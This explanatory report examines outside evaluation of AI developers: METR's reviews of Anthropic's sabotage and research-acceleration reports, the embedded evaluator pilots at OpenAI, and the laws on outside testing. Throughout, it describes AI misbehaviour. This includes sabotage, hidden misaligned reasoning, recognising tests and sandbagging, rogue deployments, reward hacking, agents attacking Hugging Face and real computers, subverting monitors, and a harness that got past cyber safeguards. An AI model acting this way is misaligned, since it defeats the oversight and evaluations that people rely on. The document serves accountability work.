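Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind in 2025, as practice for obligations that its safety framework might later impose. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

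METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process of about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams. It also saw the evidence Anthropic used to place Opus 4 below its autonomy threshold.

METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on autonomy tests. Another was that METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic responded, but METR can't publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

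The checklist led to a correction that testing the finished model could not have produced. Much of the case for low risk depended on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is poor evidence if training has taught the model to make that reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

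METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought this was unlikely, and not very dangerous in a model with such limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

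Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much it had scaled up training from one model to the next and explained how it had calculated them, but METR couldn't directly check their accuracy.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again arguing that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on the unredacted text, another draft internal critique, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections. Tests of the model's behaviour might have failed because the model recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, mainly a survey of 16 employees.

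Anthropic privately told METR that its experiment on Opus 4.6's ability to secretly complete side tasks had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised its report by March 3. METR (2026) then updated its review, dropping two significant problems and six minor ones but keeping both major objections.

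The survey mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it is the field the company understands best.

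Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to this argument. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks, but it scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on the survey. It asked the 16 employees whether better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

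METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why that result provided little reassurance that the risk was very low. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

Five of the 16 also first gave more worrying answers. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but apparently not the employees who had given reassuring ones. Four then gave a reassuring answer, and the fifth never answered directly. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong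 pressure on anyone. But employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form, especially after reading in the survey's opening line that it will help decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

METR was also uncertain whether AI's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low. A better survey couldn't have fixed this gap in the argument. Even without full automation, AI could greatly speed up research by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction.

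It concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It eventually agreed because its own tests also suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it doing so. Evidence from public use is unavailable for a model that only the company's staff use, and doesn't yet exist when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

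METR expected Anthropic to make corrections explaining the missing answer and adding that the employees had considered only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR published a second version of the review that dropped those two complaints but kept its main criticisms. Neither version covered the much stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced when METR finished both versions on April 27.

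### Had AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report varied greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a relatively lightweight review that used only the internal version of the report. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive internal data and sent staff to work at Anthropic.

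By then Anthropic was arguing mainly about the pace of its research, which is closer to the question METR had said was missing in the spring. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in the July version of Anthropic's policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to other causes, such as faster growth in computing power.

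In August, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, so the models remained below the threshold. The company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the lower confidence to the saturation of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

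Anthropic was noticeably less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

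METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. These views are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high.

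Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed mostly about how to describe an uncertain estimate close to a threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic publicly stated its best guess, that the factor was below two, but not how easily that guess could be wrong. If Anthropic had applied the precautionary rule it used for Claude Opus 4's biological safeguards, it would have treated the threshold as crossed.

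Anthropic came closer to METR's view in the autumn, when it said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and saw none of the redacted material, thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

### What METR's acceleration assessment measured

METR published the review alongside a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the study. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a small team working inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but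 Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Factor by which progress sped up |
|---|---|
| METR's central estimate from the index | 1.9 |
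| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. After considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised if the true factor were close to 1.3 or 3.

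Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one of Anthropic's recent system cards implied an acceleration factor of about 1.7. Adding the scores of newer models that Anthropic had not released raised it to about 1.9. The public models' scores alone are also consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less likely. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the finding seems unlikely to be a product of their expectations.

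METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

These estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7. A reader could conclude either that AI has not yet doubled the pace, or that the overall pace has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with the average for a period that ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

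Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in research labour. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power. In Cotra's simple model, the two are equally important, so discoveries grow with the square root of their product. With no extra computing power for experiments, three times as many discoveries would take nine times as much labour.

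Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten now, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR's experiments have shown that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The calculation would also give quite different results if labour and computing power were not equally important.

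### What Anthropic withheld from readers

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it warns readers at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic withheld very little of importance in the earlier reviews.

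| Review | What Anthropic kept private | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Small passages about training, data and differences between models | Estimates of how far training had grown, and details about Opus 4.1, were important |
| March 2026, sabotage | Five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property | No large influence |
| May 2026, automated research | Internal tests, monitoring results and details of the survey | Some reassurance, but METR still needed outside evidence |
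| November 2026, acceleration | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Large |

In the first two reviews, METR judged the redactions reasonable. In the pilot, it persuaded Anthropic to tell readers what kind of information the company had withheld about the growth in training.

Anthropic said that the November redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. Withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, so the company would have had a reason to do it even if it did not worry about fast progress. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions are difficult to describe without revealing what they removed.

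Cotra says the redacted material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is now causing most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it also includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Readers can examine the index, which shows that scores rose faster, but they can't properly check why the pace increased or whether it will continue, the two questions that matter most for deciding how dangerous the acceleration is.

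Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. So even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty can't tell whether another competent reviewer would have reached the same conclusion. Readers at least know how much is missing, because METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it.

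### The Frontier Risk Report

All of these reviews concern one developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

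METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular release, because a model can create risks inside a company long before the public can use it. It examined whether AI agents working in these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. METR combined the private information with its own tests and public sources, and considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do this.

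METR concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It predicted that as models improved, rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its private information METR could publish, and could remove the rest or have METR present it anonymously. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve or block. They could comment on a draft a week before publication, and their comments led to minor edits. This gave METR more control than it had in the spring reviews, when Anthropic could veto publication.

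The companies still had considerable influence over the evidence. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering statements that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

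A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Four companies stayed until the end, but readers can't tell whether another took part and withdrew after reading what METR had written about it. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

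## How independent are outside evaluators, and what can they not do?

Nonprofit evaluators often take no money from the AI developers they assess, but they depend on those developers for access to unreleased models, computing power and permission to publish much of what they find. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside teams work inside the companies, on terms that left each company a good deal of control. Even with better terms, evaluators would still face problems because models can recognise tests, few people know how to do this work, and there is no agreed standard for what would show that a model is safe.

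### What evaluators need from developers

Anyone can test a public model, but an evaluator who wants an unreleased model or training records has to ask the developer, which can refuse, set conditions or end the arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about the difference in power. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access, although doing so would be embarrassing.

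Evaluators also need computing power. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the autumn study of research acceleration, and OpenAI will cover computing costs for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that starts work there in December. Free computing is a much weaker conflict of interest than a fee, because an evaluator can hardly profit from it. But long tests of a model's hacking ability are expensive, so providing the computing gives the developer some influence over how thorough the work can be.

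Neither METR nor Transluce took payment for this work. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had both government and company clients by 2024. It had a contract with the British government's AI Security Institute to develop deception tests, and it had tested OpenAI's system for retraining models before OpenAI released it. An organization with both kinds of client depends less on any single company, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may later assess.

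A company that a developer might want to buy also has a financial incentive to impress that developer, even if it takes no fee for the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence.

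Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

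METR's record is some evidence that these ties don't make it lenient. In November it said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company judged they had not crossed. A group without such ties might have been harsher, but nobody can tell, because no other group had the same access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard more clearly than the operational part, because its team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware and workspace. This arrangement makes sense because confidential records are safer on the developer's own machines than on an evaluator's laptop.

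### The embedded arrangements compared

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. The table compares the five arrangements. A dash means the table gives no detail on a term, though the agreement may still cover it. For METR at Anthropic, "first study" means the acceleration study that METR published on November 5.

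| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | — | — | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing; first study took 11 weeks | Four months | — | — | Six weeks |
| Systems within reach | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training snapshots and data, test results, monitoring records | Models' internal workings | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests, past transcripts |
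| Payment | None for the first study; free use of models | — | — | — | None; OpenAI covers computing |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information, in the first study | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to block publication | None over the risk analysis | — | — | — | Results on internal-only models |
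| Use of what employees say | — | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | — | — | — |

An evaluator that takes no fee may still be restricted in other ways. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI decides which models and records Transluce can examine. METR will set its own priorities in its assessment at OpenAI, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) An evaluator could therefore be financially independent, choose its own questions and still miss a problem in a training run outside its assessment.

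Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to a reader who wants an outsider's judgement of whether they are already safe.

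### Redactions and vetoes

A developer that can't block a report may still be able to remove most of its evidence. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. According to METR, Anthropic's redaction right in the acceleration study covered any non-public information, and Anthropic used it to remove most of the key evidence.

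Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but it will be hard to apply when evidence is both confidential and embarrassing. For example, a log of a model getting past one of OpenAI's monitors would make OpenAI look bad, and it might also reveal how to get past the monitor. In that case, OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to remove the log, and readers would have to take Apollo's word for what it contained.

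Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such powers "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the pilot. They let readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but that the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceptive and a released one was not, its public report could describe only the reassuring result. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management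 will see both results.

Transluce has some protection against OpenAI narrowing the work during the pilot. It can ask for more access, and it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Its final report will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so they should be easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions.

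Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on September 22, also include time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix flaws, because publishing a flaw immediately would help attackers. This argument is weaker for a finding that attackers couldn't use, such as that a company's tests are poor at detecting deception.

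### What evaluators may do with employees' remarks

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

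The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information, but it makes interviews much less valuable as public evidence. METR used interviews in its 2025 review of Anthropic partly to check the company's own answers. If a company's approval is needed to publish an employee's statement, the company can keep what such a check finds from readers.

The company also has some control over whom evaluators talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of pre-approved employees at OpenAI. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That employee therefore couldn't discuss a complaint about OpenAI with Apollo without the company knowing about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who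 aren't on the list.

Employees may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI has dismissed researchers in a dispute over information shared with METR, and the two sides give different accounts. Whichever is right, colleagues who know about the case may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Did OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pledge followed a similar commitment from Amodei and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The November terms don't meet Altman's pledge, at least on an ordinary reading of the words. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

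Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious omission because staff discussions can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to put in an official document. Interviews can also reveal such problems, and Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

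Apollo has made similar criticisms of its arrangement with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on December 4, reports that Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

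Apollo accepted the pilot anyway, which shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position can be. An evaluator that refuses poor terms learns nothing about the company's internal models, but accepting them may help the company say that outsiders have checked its work. Apollo has the right to criticise the terms in public, which reduces this risk, and it has done so while the pilot is still under way.

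OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods.

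These replies are good reasons to start with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more. The lack of standards was already known in September. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. He worries that OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's stronger pledge might mean the company is backing away from it. He also says people should be happy about the programme, because OpenAI created it voluntarily and chose credible partners.

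OpenAI's actions next year will help show which interpretation is right. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### Which hazards the embedded work covers

The embedded work at OpenAI covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the large training run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of the monitors. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). Goodfire will help monitor and debug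 training.

None of the four assignments involves measuring how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For those hazards, the public still depends on OpenAI's own testing and on whatever outside bodies can learn from more ordinary access before release.

METR's work at Anthropic has covered the pace of automated research, one of the capabilities in the company's safety framework. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, so embedded work at the company could extend further into biology. It is also working with the consulting company Accenture and is in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

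### Testing during development and evaluation awareness

For years, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model that a company uses internally could start running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor months before its release. The risk also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by testing the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

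Embedding evaluators inside the company can help with all of this, but only in the parts of the company they can reach. A team that examines one training run still knows little about the others. When a contract forbids publishing results about internal-only models, evaluators can study the stage before release, which may be more dangerous, but the public learns only about released models.

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform deliberately: high scores might lead OpenAI to train the ability out of it or block its release. The model still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a related task.

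The model's reasoning makes this result less reassuring. Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model knew it was in a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have answered as honestly without that suspicion. Access to the reasoning let Apollo discover this weakness in its evidence, but it did not show how the model would behave when it believed the consequences were real.

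### No agreed standard of proof

OpenAI's playbook shows how much a test result can depend on technical choices. It distinguishes tests of a model's best performance, comparisons of models under equal conditions, and tests of safeguards. Each needs a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that preserved the important information from earlier in a long attempt, so an outside evaluator who used a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

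Larger computing budgets can raise scores too, so OpenAI recommends describing a result as a lower bound if it is still improving as the budget grows. It also wants evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success, since an attack that works one time in 50 may still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six hours. Two competent evaluators could therefore report very different abilities for the same model if they disagreed about what counts as reward hacking.

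OpenAI now shares advice on elicitation with evaluators and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. This should prevent some underestimates of what its models can do. But outsiders then rely on the developer for advice on getting the best performance from its model, so they might miss an ability that OpenAI's staff also missed. The AI Security Institute went further when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, with its experts using Codex to build a custom harness for an attack that got past the safeguards on every kind of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

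The playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the main subject of OpenAI's embedded programme. Evaluators have proposed different approaches, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, much as auditors do in other industries. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

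Apollo's assignment at OpenAI follows this design. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would disprove that claim, but confirming it would require looking almost everywhere that OpenAI uses its models. With narrow access, Apollo could find a problem much more easily than it could rule one out, so finding nothing would be fairly weak reassurance.

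Cotra doubts that checking companies' claims is the right place to start. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so an evaluator could verify every claim and still miss a major risk. Cotra would have investigators form their own hypotheses and look for many kinds of evidence. METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to this approach because METR can choose what to look for within the training run.

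Testing specific claims produces a result readers can understand and compare with other companies' results, but the developer influences the questions. An open-ended investigation is more likely to find something the developer overlooked, but its quality depends more on the investigators' skill, and it is harder to tell when they have searched enough.

### Too few evaluators

Skilled investigators are scarce. METR had only a small team for its first study at Anthropic, and it has since also taken on work at OpenAI. Gyges considers METR too small to be a meaningful check even on Anthropic alone. A small team can settle a narrow question, such as how fast a company's benchmark scores are rising, but it can't follow everything a large AI company does with its models.

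Relying on a few organizations also means that their mistakes may go unnoticed. In EconoTimes' report on METR's work at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded studies are especially hard to repeat because another team would need the same permission from the developer and the same confidential records. More evaluators would help, but a larger field would not automatically be more independent, because many people with the right skills already work for AI companies or know people who do.

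### Evaluators' own security

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model or a company's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

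An agent in a hacking test might also attack a real computer instead of the practice one, as Anthropic's models did in three incidents. METR's first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party. Government testers face such problems too. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in 2026. During such a pause, the public has to rely more on developers for evidence about the most dangerous hacking abilities.

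Working on a developer's premises and machines reduces the risk of theft, and OpenAI's programme provides a secure on-site environment for this reason. But working there also makes evaluators more dependent on the company, which controls the building, the computers and the accounts. An evaluator doing the same work on its own systems would need security good enough to protect a frontier model, which would be very expensive for a small nonprofit.

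## Must developers let outsiders check, and do they act on what is found?

In the United States, a frontier developer can usually refuse to let outsiders test its models. Federal arrangements are voluntary. California and New York require disclosure but not outside testing, while Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The European Union's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to bring in outside evaluators. When outsiders report a serious problem, developers seldom announce a fix and credit them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) found a specific public response to only about one in seven of the most serious findings, but it could not count fixes companies made quietly.

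### What laws and pledges require

A rule can require a developer to test its model, publish the results, let outsiders check its work, or respond to what they find. These duties are separate. For instance, a company can publish a long safety report without letting anyone check it.

| | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Publication | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; one way to comply with the binding AI Act | Required | Full report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary | Required, with exceptions |
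| California's SB 53 | In force | By methods the developer chooses | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developer must disclose how far it used them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | By methods the developer chooses | Safety framework | Annual audit of compliance |
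| Federal hacking tests | Voluntary | By the government | None; the tests are classified | Government access for up to 30 days |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal monitoring | A plan for safety controls | External auditor |

None of the duties in the table requires a developer to respond publicly to an outside evaluator's finding. California requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but a tester's discovery that a model could help someone make a weapon does not count as an incident under that law.

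The EU's rules on outside testing go furthest. Developers that sign the Code must test their most capable models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. Signatories must also send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, or explain why they have none.

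A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act, but can try to show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in 2025. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California relies more on the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. A large developer must state in its risk assessment summary to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully state that none did. The Carnegie report supports the law but describes it as only a first step, and says that California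 needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

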